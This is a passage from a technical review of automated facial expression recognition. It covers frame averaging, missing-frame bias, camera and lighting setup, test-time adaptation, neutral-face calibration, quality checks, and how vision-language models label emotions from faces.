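The peak rises as soon as the smile starts but stays high for 3 seconds after it ends. The short smile does not change the median at all, and neither would a face box that slipped for half a second, so the median cannot be used to tell a brief expression from a brief error.

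Savchenko writes that emotions can change quickly, so software needs to recognise them with less than a second of delay. None of the averaging rules in the table meets that limit with a 3-second window, the length one chatbot uses.

Many published results come from centred windows, which combine the frames before and after the one they label. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Expression Recognition* (Sun and Gao, 2026) used a centred window of 101 frames, so each label requires 50 later frames, or about 1.7 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. A live system would have to wait for those frames, which a finished recording already contains.

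### Frames that drop out of the average

An average usually covers only the frames in which the software found a face. Leaving out the other frames can bias the average, because people turn away, look down or cover their mouths for reasons that can be related to how they feel.

Suppose a student looks at the screen for 40 seconds with a valence of +0.2, then frowns over a notebook for 20 seconds with a valence of −0.4. The average for the whole minute is 0. If the software finds the face in 95% of the frames that show the student looking at the screen and 20% of those that show the student looking down, the average becomes

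(38 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.4) ÷ 42 = +0.14

The student appears mildly pleased because most of the frowning is missing from the average. The resulting error equals the covariance between detection (1 for a found face, 0 for a missed one) and the true score, divided by the detection rate. In this example, the error is 0.10 ÷ 0.70. Recording for longer doesn't reduce it if the student keeps behaving the same way.

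*Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder* reports that FACET, a commercial program that needs to detect the eyes and the face, could analyse expressions only while participants faced the screen. If one group looked away more often than another, or at different moments, a comparison of their averages could reflect where they looked as well as their expressions.

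Missing frames can also make a gradual change of expression look sudden. *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition* (2026) describes a program that looks for signs of ambivalence in video. The program builds a sequence from up to 500 face regions it has kept and passes it to a network that analyses changes over time. If a person looks away for two seconds, the frames from before and after the gap can end up next to each other in that sequence.

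The same selection can affect training. Cruz, Bhanu and Yang (2011) used video in which extreme head positions sometimes hid the front of the face, and they excluded frames without a detected frontal face from their training data. A classifier trained this way learns from few examples of turned heads, so it is likely to do worst on frames where the detector barely finds a face.

An average over time can mix two people's expressions. Sun and Gao's program uses the largest face when a frame contains several, so if a colleague leans closer to the camera, the next second of the average could come from the colleague's face. *HSEmotion Team at the 7th ABAW Challenge* (2024) describes tests of both this rule and an average over all the faces in the frame.

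### Direct comparisons with human labels

The clearest comparisons come from the 2026 round of ABAW, a competition in which programs label every frame of videos filmed outside laboratories. Two teams each reported results for one program with and without averaging over neighbouring frames. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) tested expressions, valence and arousal, and action units. Sun and Gao tested only expressions, with a program that also used the videos' sound. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and give every category equal weight. The valence and arousal figures measure agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

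| Team | Output | Single frames | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Gao | Expressions, F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| Savchenko and Tsypliakova | Expressions, F1 | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| Savchenko and Tsypliakova | Valence, agreement | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| Savchenko and Tsypliakova | Arousal, agreement | 0.538 | 0.615 |
| Savchenko and Tsypliakova | Action units, F1 | 53.7 | 54.6 |

Averaging helped in every case, but the gains were modest. The error model predicts this if most mistakes come from bias or from confusion between categories.

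The choice of rule for combining frames made little difference. Sun and Gao divided their data in five ways and averaged the results. Single frames scored 48.4, the mean scored 51.1, and the median scored 51.2. The most frequent label and a mean that gives nearby frames more weight each scored about 51.0. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points between the five divisions, so the differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. Disagreement between the rules, as in the ten-frame example, is therefore probably uncommon in this kind of video.

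Sun and Gao tried windows from 3 to 205 frames and found that the score for the mean began to fall at 105 frames, or 3.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. Their final program scored 53.7 on the videos they used for development but 39.1 on the competition's test videos, a drop several times as large as any gain from averaging.

Action units need much shorter windows than labels such as "happy", which often apply for several seconds, because a lip movement may be over in a fraction of a second. *Multi-View Dynamic Facial Action Unit Detection* (Romero, León and Arbeláez, 2017) applied a median to windows of 3 to 11 frames, kept short to avoid erasing brief movements that the program had detected correctly. Seven frames worked best, but raised the F1 score only from 62.6 to 63.0. Action units also gained the least from averaging in Savchenko and Tsypliakova's tests.

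All of these tests compare a program's answer for a frame with a human label for that frame. They show that neighbouring frames help to label the one in the middle, but not how well a single frame represents a whole clip.

### One well-chosen frame against a whole clip

In *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions*, Kim, Küster and colleagues (2023) compared single frames with whole clips. They ran FACET on 162 videos, each labelled with one of six emotions. From each video they took six frames, one with the highest score for each emotion. In a video of surprise, for example, one frame showed the peak of surprise and the other five showed the moments that looked most like anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness.

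FACET recognised the labelled emotion best from the frame where that emotion peaked, less well from the whole video, and clearly worst from the other five frames. Compared with those five frames, the odds of a correct answer were about 6.5 times as high for the whole video and about 41 times as high for the peak frame.

Choosing the peak frame for the correct emotion makes a single frame look better than it would be in practice. The researchers could do this because they knew each video's label, but a live system has no label to show which emotion's peak to use. The other five frames are a harsh test because each shows the moment when the face looked most like a wrong answer. A random frame would probably give a result between these two extremes.

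The choice between a whole video and its peak frame seems to matter less for people. When 303 people judged 48 of the videos and frames from them, they did about equally well with the whole video and the correct peak frame, and worse with the other frames. Kim and colleagues also warn that changing light during a video can make software miss a peak that a trained person would recognise.

### Networks trained on video

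The mean, the median, the peak and the most frequent label don't depend on the order of the frames, so they can't distinguish a smile that is forming from one that is fading. A network trained on video can, because it receives the frames in order. Georgiou and colleagues call this dynamic recognition, as opposed to static recognition from single images.

To measure how much this helps, *From Static to Dynamic* (2023) added small trainable modules to an image network and tested it on 16 frames from each clip in the DFEW and FERV39k collections.

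| Version of the network | Accuracy on DFEW | Accuracy on FERV39k |
|---|---|---|
| No added modules | 68.6% | 46.0% |
| Modules that treat each frame separately | 72.4% | 50.9% |
| Modules that compare frames over time | 76.0% | 51.2% |
| Both kinds combined | 76.2% | 52.6% |

Only part of the improvement from the first row to the third came from comparing frames over time, which added 3.6 points on DFEW and 0.2 on FERV39k. Modules that ignored time produced about half of the improvement on DFEW and nearly all of it on FERV39k.

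Older results on AFEW, a collection of acted expressions, were just as mixed. In *Frame attention networks for facial expression recognition in videos* (2019), a network that learned how much weight to give each frame was 2.36 points more accurate than its baseline. *Expression Snippet Transformer for Robust Video-based Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) lists accuracies of 44.6% to 51.2% for earlier methods that worked frame by frame and 30.1% to 52.5% for those that used sequences. The paper's own network, which divides a video into short snippets, reached 54.3%.

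A video network needs all the frames in its clip before it can process them together. In *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding*, the processing alone took 401 milliseconds with one method and 319 with another on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. A laptop would probably take longer. A running mean needs almost no computation beyond scoring each frame.

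### Averages over whole clips

A long average can perform poorly on unposed expressions, as a test of the commercial program AFFDEX shows. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) used 250 clips from five databases, 50 for each of five emotions. Most of the people in them were reacting to films chosen to produce an emotion. The clips lasted from 5 seconds to 2 minutes 9 seconds, and the answer for each was the emotion with the highest average score across all its frames.

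AFFDEX labelled 34.4% of the clips correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was right for 94% of the happiness clips, but only 24% of the surprise clips, 24% of the disgust clips, 16% of the fear clips and 14% of the sadness clips. It also labelled 85 of the 200 other clips as happiness, so only about 36% of its happiness labels were right.

The study did not test single frames, so it doesn't show whether averaging raised or lowered the accuracy. Averaging could have lowered it. In the longest clip, one second of fear that raised the fear score from 0.1 to 0.9 would add only 0.006 to the average fear score. A faint smile that raised the happiness score by 0.01 throughout the clip would add more to the average happiness score. But people may also smile during a frightening film, so the program's result could match their expressions and still differ from the label.

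Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked 40 young Japanese adults to hold a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each, and to repeat all three after a 30-minute break. Kokoro Sensor, a commercial program, labelled every frame as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers gave each 30-second block its most frequent label.

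They called a block stable if at least 75% of its frames had the same label. Of the 120 blocks, 104 were stable, and they kept the unstable blocks in the main analysis. The next table gives kappa with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance.

| Comparison | Agreement between sessions | Agreement with the requested expression |
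|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.76) | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.67) |
| Positive against neutral | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.95) |
| Negative against neutral | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.57) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |

If two labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.85 would mean agreement in about 93% of cases, and a kappa of 0.36 would mean agreement in 68%. Kokoro Sensor was therefore reliable for smiles but not for negative expressions, even with 30 seconds of video for each reading.

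Frame-to-frame noise can explain little of this. At 30 frames per second, a block would contain 900 frames. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, these would be equivalent to about 47 independent frames, and averaging them would reduce the noise by a factor of nearly 7. The stability rule did not identify the problem either. It tests whether the labels within a block are consistent, and they can be consistently wrong. Results for stable blocks were about the same or only slightly better.

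Participants may have caused some of the disagreement. They could have posed sadness in one session and disgust in the other, or posed the same emotion less strongly the second time. Yoshihara and colleagues also suspect that holding an expression for 30 seconds tired participants' facial muscles, so their expressions returned towards neutral. The study's design can't separate these changes from errors in the software.

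## What makes readings steadier

Remedies can adjust the room, the picture, the network or the finished reading. The earliest have an advantage, because no later step can recover detail that the camera didn't record.

### Moving the camera and the lamp

A laptop camera 25 cm below the eyes of someone 60 cm away views the face from below at an angle of about 23 degrees. If the head stays upright, the lip corners of the mouth shape used earlier appear to shift down by 3.8 mm, enough to resemble a slight frown. Raising the laptop on a 20 cm stand reduces the angle to 5 degrees and the shift to 0.8 mm.

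A lens with a narrower field of view captures a distant face in more pixels. A 15 cm face at 3 m is 55 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view and 119 pixels wide with a 30-degree one. But at that distance the narrower view is only 1.6 m across, so people can easily step out of the picture.

A large, soft lamp next to the camera reduces bias and noise because it softens shadows and lets the camera use a short exposure and low gain. However, frontal light can hide a faint frown.

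When comparing two readings of the same person, keeping the setup constant matters more than perfecting it, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels any bias they share.

Kristensen, Ebdrup and colleagues (2026), in *Subtle impairments of facial emotion expressions*, filmed their participants from the front and checked every video for tilted heads. They also found very small correlations between head angles and OpenFace's action-unit scores. Correlating the two would reveal an error that grows with head movement, but not one caused by a tilt that all participants shared.

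### Correcting the picture

Software can brighten a dark face by stretching its pixel values over a wider range. This helps if the classifier learned mostly from well-lit faces, but it doesn't remove the noise. If the values on a face run from 10 to 40, stretching them to 0–255 still leaves at most 31 shades and makes the grain 8.5 times as strong. In the classroom example, brightening would leave the darker-skinned student's face grainier than the other student's.

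There is little direct evidence on how much brightening helps expression readings. In the low-light RAF-DB comparison, even the best program was much less accurate than it was on ordinary pictures.

Roll is easier to correct. If a service finds no face, an application can rotate the picture 30 degrees each way and try again. This takes up to two extra requests and would probably have let Microsoft and Affectiva detect many of the tilted faces they missed.

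Correcting yaw requires more guesswork. A program can fit a three-dimensional head model to the landmarks, copy the visible skin onto it and turn the model to the front. It must then fill in the skin that the camera couldn't see. Copying the near cheek turns a one-sided smirk into a symmetrical smile, while a generative network fills the gap with features typical of its training faces.

The AFAR toolbox uses three-dimensional registration to produce normalised face videos. It still failed on most faces at 45 degrees in the four-camera test, so this kind of processing doesn't guarantee a reading at large angles.

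*DeepFN* tests the more drastic step of transferring each person's expression onto a common face. Action-unit networks tested on people they hadn't seen in training scored 55% on ordinary pictures and 59.6% on pictures of the common face. Networks trained for the individual scored 60.3%, so the transfer closed most of the gap. This result doesn't show how well the transfer handles a turned head.

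Redrawing a face can also erase faint expressions. In *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) compared redrawing with adjusting the numbers that a network extracts from the face. On videos of people receiving painful heat, the best redrawing method had an F1 score of 71.7, while their own method, which adjusts the numbers, scored 78.3. They attribute the difference to blur and distortions from redrawing.

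Enlarging small faces with software has the same weakness. In the tests described earlier, the best enlargement program gained about 2 points over a plain network, while retraining MA-Net on small faces gained at least 10. The tests aren't directly comparable, but retraining seems the better option to try first.

### Training on varied pictures

Training on varied pictures reduces the bias that comes from unfamiliar conditions. Developers can shrink, darken, blur and recolour the pictures they already have, and the expression labels stay valid. To vary the viewing angle, they can render three-dimensional recordings from several sides, as Valstar and colleagues did for FERA 2017. The extra work falls mainly on the developer, because the finished network runs just as fast.

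Pooling collections also adds variety, but the results can disappoint. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one or two collections and tested them on another. The table gives the networks' accuracy before any adaptation.

| Tested on | Trained on one collection | Trained on the other | Trained on both |
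|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 72.2% (AffectNet) | 81.0% (FERPlus) | 77.0% |
| FERPlus | 58.8% (AffectNet) | 74.5% (RAF-DB) | 70.6% |
| AffectNet | 49.5% (RAF-DB) | 41.8% (FERPlus) | 46.8% |

In all three tests, the network trained on both collections did worse than the better of the two networks trained on a single collection. A second collection adds new faces and lighting, but its pictures are also labelled differently. Altering existing pictures avoids this inconsistency, although edited darkness and blur only approximate real conditions.

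### Adapting to new conditions at run time

A network can also keep adjusting after release, using the unlabelled video it analyses. *FIESTA* (Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this separately for each video.

They started with an image network that had about 92 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and trained it on some 387,000 pictures from three collections. For a new video, FIESTA takes between one and three frames and treats the network's own labels for them as correct. It then calculates a Fisher score for each weight, which measures how sharply the error on those frames responds to a change in that weight:

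φᵢ = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ (∂*L* ÷ ∂θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the weight, *L* is the error on one frame, and the sum runs over the *N* frames. FIESTA selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores in the network's early layers, about 22,000 in all, and leaves the others unchanged.

Next, FIESTA finds the stretches of video where the predictions change most and smooths their scores with a median over time. It then adjusts the selected weights in four small steps to bring the frame-by-frame scores closer to the smoothed ones, and the adjusted network labels the video.

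The table shows results on videos from Aff-Wild2, a collection filmed outside laboratories. F1 scores are out of 100. TENT is an older method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident.

| Method | Weights updated | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 32.5 |
| TENT | 203,000 | 26.9 |
| Smoothed target, all layers | 91.8 million | 30.0 |
| Smoothed target, early layers | 456,000 | 34.5 |
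| FIESTA | 22,000 | 35.0 |

FIESTA gained 2.5 points, but updating all the early layers had already gained 2.0, so the Fisher scores mainly made the update smaller. The researchers also compared settings on the same videos they used to report the gain, so it may be smaller on new videos.

The smoothed target limits which errors FIESTA can correct. If a badly placed lamp lowers the happiness score in every frame, it also lowers the target. Honarmand and colleagues argue that training for consistency also makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input, which could reduce some bias, but they didn't test lighting, distance or angle separately. They also didn't compare FIESTA with smoothing the original network's scores. Smoothing takes much less computation and raised two ABAW teams' scores by 2.1 and 3.5 points.

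Other methods can greatly reduce accuracy. Turnbull and colleagues tested eight, including SHOT, which adjusts a network towards its own confident labels while encouraging it to use all the emotions. With a network trained on FERPlus, SHOT raised accuracy on AffectNet by 11.3 points but lowered it on RAF-DB by 13.9. When a network was both trained and tested on RAF-DB, SHOT lowered its accuracy by 23 points. Encouraging a network to use all the emotions is particularly risky with real video, where one person may look neutral for minutes.

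Turnbull and colleagues found that the best adaptation method depended on how far the new faces differed from the training faces and how noisy their labels were. A live system has no labels, so it can't measure their noise directly. Adapting with SHOT also raised processing time from 125 to 460 milliseconds and memory use from 3.6 to 13 gigabytes.

One safeguard is to restrict what the system learns from. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) stores examples of the person's face instead of changing the network's weights. It adds a frame to the store of reliable examples only if the network is confident and the frame's label matches both the majority of the last three frames and reference examples from similar people.

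On the heat-pain videos, the method was 81.0% accurate with these checks and 78.7% without them. An ordinary retrained network was 69.7% accurate. But for one of the ten test subjects, the method did worse than all eight competing methods, with an F1 score of only 33 while the others scored at least 40.

### Calibrating to a person's neutral face

Some people have downturned lip corners or low brows even when their faces are at rest. In *One-Frame Calibration with Siamese Network in Facial Action Unit Recognition*, Feng and de Sa (2024) point out that even human experts sometimes can't judge a facial movement from one picture of an unfamiliar person. They propose calibrating with a single picture of the person's neutral face.

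The simplest calibration subtracts the neutral score from each later score:

calibrated score = score now − score at rest

Subtracting a person's resting score from later scores removes the bias due to their features. For example, if their resting face scores 1.2 for AU15 (lowered lip corners) and the current frame scores 2.0, the calibrated score is 0.8. The subtraction also removes any camera or lighting bias that adds the same amount to both scores. If the person calibrates by daylight and works by lamplight, the difference between the two lighting biases remains in the calibrated score. A single neutral frame also adds its own noise to every result, so averaging the resting score over a few seconds is safer.

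When no neutral recording exists, software can estimate the resting face from the video. Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson describe the approach behind OpenFace's version in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection*. OpenFace takes the median over the video as the resting face, which assumes that the person is neutral most of the time.

*Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (Namba, Sato and colleagues, 2021) tested such corrections on posed expressions, internet videos and conversations. The scores below use the same measure as the four-camera test, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

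| Program | Posed | Internet videos | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace, uncorrected | 0.891 | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| OpenFace, normalised to the person | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.717 |
| AFAR, uncorrected | 0.831 | 0.630 | 0.701 |
| AFAR, normalised to the person | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.721 |
| FaceReader 7, uncorrected | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.581 |
| FaceReader 7, calibrated | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.581 |

FaceReader's results were the same to three decimal places with and without calibration. This suggests that calibration barely changed the action-unit scores, so the test provides little evidence about whether a working correction for the resting face would help.

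Normalisation made OpenFace and AFAR worse on posed expressions and slightly better on the other two kinds of video, although none of the pairwise differences was statistically significant. The posed result surprised the researchers. A likely reason for the worse scores is that people who pose on request hold the expression for much of the clip. If someone raises their brows for six seconds out of ten, the median frame has raised brows, and subtracting it removes the movement. OpenFace's score for AU2 (raised outer brows) fell from 0.911 to 0.689.

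Normalisation should help most in long recordings with a fixed camera and mostly neutral faces. It is risky for short clips, and for anyone who frowns through a whole session, because the frown becomes the baseline. Recording a neutral face separately avoids both problems.

Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* that retraining a network on neutral video alone made it less accurate. On the heat-pain videos, retraining with the SHOT method cut accuracy from 68.6% to 50.4%, about the same as guessing between "pain" and "neutral". A network that sees only neutral examples of a person learns to classify that person as neutral. Their own method, which generates the missing pain expressions on the person's face, reached 80.2%.

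The number-based method described earlier also needs only neutral pictures, and it raised the average F1 score from 65.2 to 78.3. Its lowest score was 58.1, for an older participant, up from 45.8 without adaptation. These tests used ten people in a laboratory. They show that software can learn a person's features, but they don't establish whether it works in a badly lit room.

### Quality checks and when to withhold a reading

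A quality check rejects pictures that are too poor to correct. Suppose a program returns a reading only if the face is at least 64 pixels wide, has an average brightness between 60 and 200, and has a yaw of no more than 30 degrees. The next table shows invented results of applying this rule to 1,000 frames.

| Frames | Number | Right | Wrong | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within all limits | 600 | 480 | 120 | 4.0 |
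| Only the face is too small | 100 | 65 | 35 | 1.9 |
| Only the yaw is too large | 130 | 78 | 52 | 1.5 |
| Only the brightness is outside the limits | 120 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Outside two or three limits | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |

Without the check, the program returns 1,000 readings, and 69.8% are right. With it, the program returns 600, and 80% are right. The check withholds 182 wrong readings but also 218 right ones.

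Under the earlier scoring, a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one −*c*, so a group of frames is worth reading when its accuracy is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The last column gives the value of *c* at which each group breaks even. A designer might set *c* at 0.5 for a music player and reject only the last group, or set it at 3 for a system that alerts a nurse and keep only the first.

Yang and colleagues' brightness tests show the same trade-off with real pictures. The following figures are for Amazon, per 1,000 pictures, and assume that the original and its six darker or brighter versions are equally common.

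| Brightness change accepted | Right | Wrong | No reading | Accuracy of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 686 | 300 | 14 | 69.6% |
| Up to 50% | 577 | 137 | 286 | 80.8% |
| Up to 25% | 370 | 59 | 571 | 86.2% |

The first limit removes more wrong readings than right ones. Tightening it to 25% removes 208 right readings and prevents 78 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong label is more than about 2.7 times the benefit of a right one.

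Limits also need setting for each program, since programs differ in how much yaw they tolerate.

Many researchers filter frames by the program's own confidence score instead. Kristensen and colleagues analysed 45-second videos of 108 people at high risk of psychosis and 65 healthy volunteers. They dropped every frame in which OpenFace's confidence was below 80% and excluded anyone with less than 90% valid frames. Because this score measures how well OpenFace is tracking the facial landmarks, the filter removes lost or badly tracked faces, but a well-tracked face can still get a wrong action-unit score.

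### Who and what a quality check leaves out

Discarded frames are rarely a random sample. In the earlier window example, a minimum pixel value of 60 would accept frames of the lighter-skinned student, whose cheek measured 69, and could reject those of the darker-skinned student, whose cheek measured 37, for the whole lesson. Lowering the minimum would keep the darker-skinned student's frames, but their readings would be noisier.

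Participants in the study by Kristensen and colleagues had to audition as the most interesting person in the country, and clinicians also rated their eye contact during the task. People who looked down or covered their faces were probably more likely to fall below the 90% limit. If so, the remaining sample would be more at ease with a camera than the group it represents.

Discarding frames also changes how much each person counts. If software keeps 95% of one student's frames and 40% of another's, an average over all frames gives the first student 2.4 times as much weight. Averaging each student's frames first, and then averaging across students, gives them equal weight, but the second student's average still describes only the frames that were kept. Reporting the share of frames kept for each person and group would at least show these gaps.

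### Sending each picture to a different service

Yang and colleagues propose measuring the defect in a picture and sending the picture to the service that handles that defect best, or discarding it if its quality is too poor. They recommend Baidu for dark pictures, Amazon for severe overexposure, Amazon or Face++ for strong blur, and Microsoft or Face++ for medium or strong grain.

Baidu alone labels 77.3% of the altered pictures correctly. Choosing the most accurate service for each of the 26 alterations raises this to 81.8%, and the choice differs from Baidu for only six of them. This estimate is a best case, because it assumes that software identifies every defect and its strength correctly, and it uses the same pictures to choose the services and to score them. Real pictures also combine defects.

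Routing can also make readings less reliable. If a room gets darker and the picture grainier, the system might switch from Baidu to Microsoft, which often mistook anger for neutral, so an unchanged angry face could become "neutral". An application that tracks someone over time may do better with one slightly less accurate service, or at least needs to record which service produced each reading.

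## When a vision-language model reads the face itself

Some chatbots receive an emotion label from separate software, while others use a vision-language model, a general model that accepts images as well as text, to read the face directly. A developer can send the model a webcam frame, list seven emotions and ask which one the face shows. The model has no dedicated expression classifier, and often no software finds or aligns the face beforehand.

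### From pixels to a word

In the usual design of a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*). Common encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP were trained on pictures paired with text.

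The encoder typically divides the picture into square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The language model processes these lists along with the question and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It then writes the emotion label as text, using these probabilities to choose each token.

Distance matters more for a vision-language model than for a program that crops the face, because the software may shrink the whole frame before dividing it into patches. One version of Google's PaliGemma, for example, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. The table shows the effect of shrinking the earlier laptop camera's frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 224.

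| Distance | Face width in the frame | Face width after shrinking | Patches across the face | A 5 mm lip movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 333 pixels | 58 pixels | 4.2 | 1.9 pixels |
| 1 m | 166 pixels | 29 pixels | 2.1 | 1.0 pixel |
| 2 m | 83 pixels | 15 pixels | 1.0 | 0.5 pixels |
| 3 m | 55 pixels | 10 pixels | 0.7 | 0.3 pixels |

At 2 m, a single patch is as wide as the whole face. Many newer models accept larger pictures or cut them into tiles, so they lose less detail. Cropping the picture to the face before sending it avoids most of the loss with any model.

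Encoders usually adjust brightness by the same fixed amounts for every picture, so a dark face stays dark. A tilted head stays tilted because no step finds the eyes and rotates the picture. The model can therefore handle dark or tilted faces only as well as its training allows.

Without a face detector, there is no detection rate, and the model can output "neutral" even when the face is too small or dark to make out.

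### Twenty models on 11,072 faces

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on the test pictures from the RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and SFEW 2.0 collections. Every model got the same instructions and a list of possible labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Collection | Best model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | InternVL3-38B | 78.7 | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| FERPlus | LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B | 72.3 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
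| AffectNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| SFEW 2.0 | LLaVA-Next-34B | 48.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| All four | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.6 | 22.9 | 23.2 |

Jamróz and colleagues' dedicated network, trained on RAF-DB, scored 92% on that dataset and 49% on AffectNet, which was new to it. The best general model therefore scored well below the network on RAF-DB and about the same on AffectNet, although the two papers may not have used identical test sets.

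The two OpenAI models did far worse than the rest. Zhang and colleagues examined the two models' responses and concluded that most of the errors came from blurry faces, which the models tended to label "neutral".

This seems to have happened with nearly every picture. GPT-4o's average F1 score over all eight emotions was 5.0 out of 100, close to the 4.7 that a program would get by always answering "neutral". Such a program's accuracy *a* would equal the share of neutral faces, and its F1 score for neutral would be 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*), or 37.2 when *a* is 22.9%. Its score for each of the other seven emotions would be zero.

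Blur is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most of the same pictures correctly. The instructions may also have played a part. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) told an OpenAI model to always make its best guess, even if the image was unclear. It was 52.6% accurate on 3,500 AffectNet pictures. The comparison is loose, because the pictures covered seven emotions instead of eight and the paper calls the model GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4o-mini in others.

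Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model, UniFER-7B, which reached 68.8% on the benchmark. They first taught it to reason using 229,394 worked examples, after removing those whose text described the face as too blurry. The filtering made the examples cleaner, but it also removed pictures that could have taught the model to handle blurry faces.

### Why "neutral" is a bias

Suppose two models each label 40 of 100 blurry frames of an angry face correctly. The first spreads its 60 errors evenly over six other emotions, so each wrong label appears only 10 times and anger is still the most frequent label. The second labels all 60 remaining frames "neutral", which then outnumbers anger. Combining frames by choosing the most frequent label therefore corrects only the first model's errors, even though both models are equally accurate on single frames.

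A default answer of "neutral" is also hard to notice, because a calm face would get the same label. If a classroom gets darker during the afternoon, a system with this bias could report that the students are calming down.

Models can answer that no listed expression is visible even when the picture is clear. *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 people to film themselves expressing emojis, transferred their movements to synthetic faces on a white background, and had about 30 people judge each clip. Models could answer "None" if they saw no listed expression. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly included "None" among its two answers for 3.4% of the clips, GPT-5.6-Terra for 18.2%, and four open models for 29% to 60%.

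*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found that every system tested was biased towards happiness. The bias was strongest in the vision-language models, whose F1 scores for fear and anger were often near zero.

Vision-language models may favor emotion labels that are common words. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) compared models' F1 scores for 11 emotions with how often each emotion's name appears in English books. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Eleven emotions are too few to establish a cause, and dedicated video networks also did worst on rare emotions. But if a poor view of the face leaves several labels almost equally likely, a preference for common words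 could determine the answer.

A model may also rely on one conspicuous feature, such as visible teeth. Tsangko and colleagues marked whether teeth were visible in each picture. GPT-4o's recall, averaged over emotions, was 0.56 with visible teeth and 0.45 without. When it wrongly labelled teeth as visible, recall fell to 0.33 and most of its answers were "happiness". A bright reflection on the lips of a small face might cause the same mistake, though nobody seems to have tested this.

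### What the written answer leaves out

A vision-language model's written label doesn't show how close the other labels came. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using EmoNet-Face-HQ, a collection of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (strongest).

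The collection's creators had asked models to write a list of ratings and concluded that, on average, vision-language models were hardly better than random guessing. One of their prompts demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that would otherwise have named three had to add 22 more, and each one that the experts had rated zero counted against it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the experts was −0.001 with this prompt and 0.432 with another that didn't fix the number of emotions.

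Hallmen and colleagues kept the portraits and expert ratings but asked a separate question for each emotion, such as whether the face expresses anger. Instead of collecting a written answer, they read the probabilities of the next token:

P(yes) = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

They then ranked the portraits by P(yes) and converted the ranks to the 0–7 scale so that each rating appeared as often as it did in the experts' ratings. They worked out the conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that the models were not tested on the same expert ratings used to set the conversion.

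For one portrait, a model's written list left out elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84% of the portraits, so the probability contained information that was missing from the list.

The next table gives the average agreement for eleven open models on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most.

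| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Models' written ratings with one expert | 0.425 |
| Models' yes-probabilities with one expert | 0.553 |
| A network trained for this task with one expert | 0.555 |
| The average of three experts with the fourth | 0.563 |

The models scored below a second expert on average when their written ratings were used, but all eleven scored above a second expert when probabilities were used instead. Only one model was significantly better than the average of three experts, which is a stricter standard.

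About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time and the rest from using probabilities. Turning each probability back into a yes or no reduced agreement to 0.362, below that of the written ratings.

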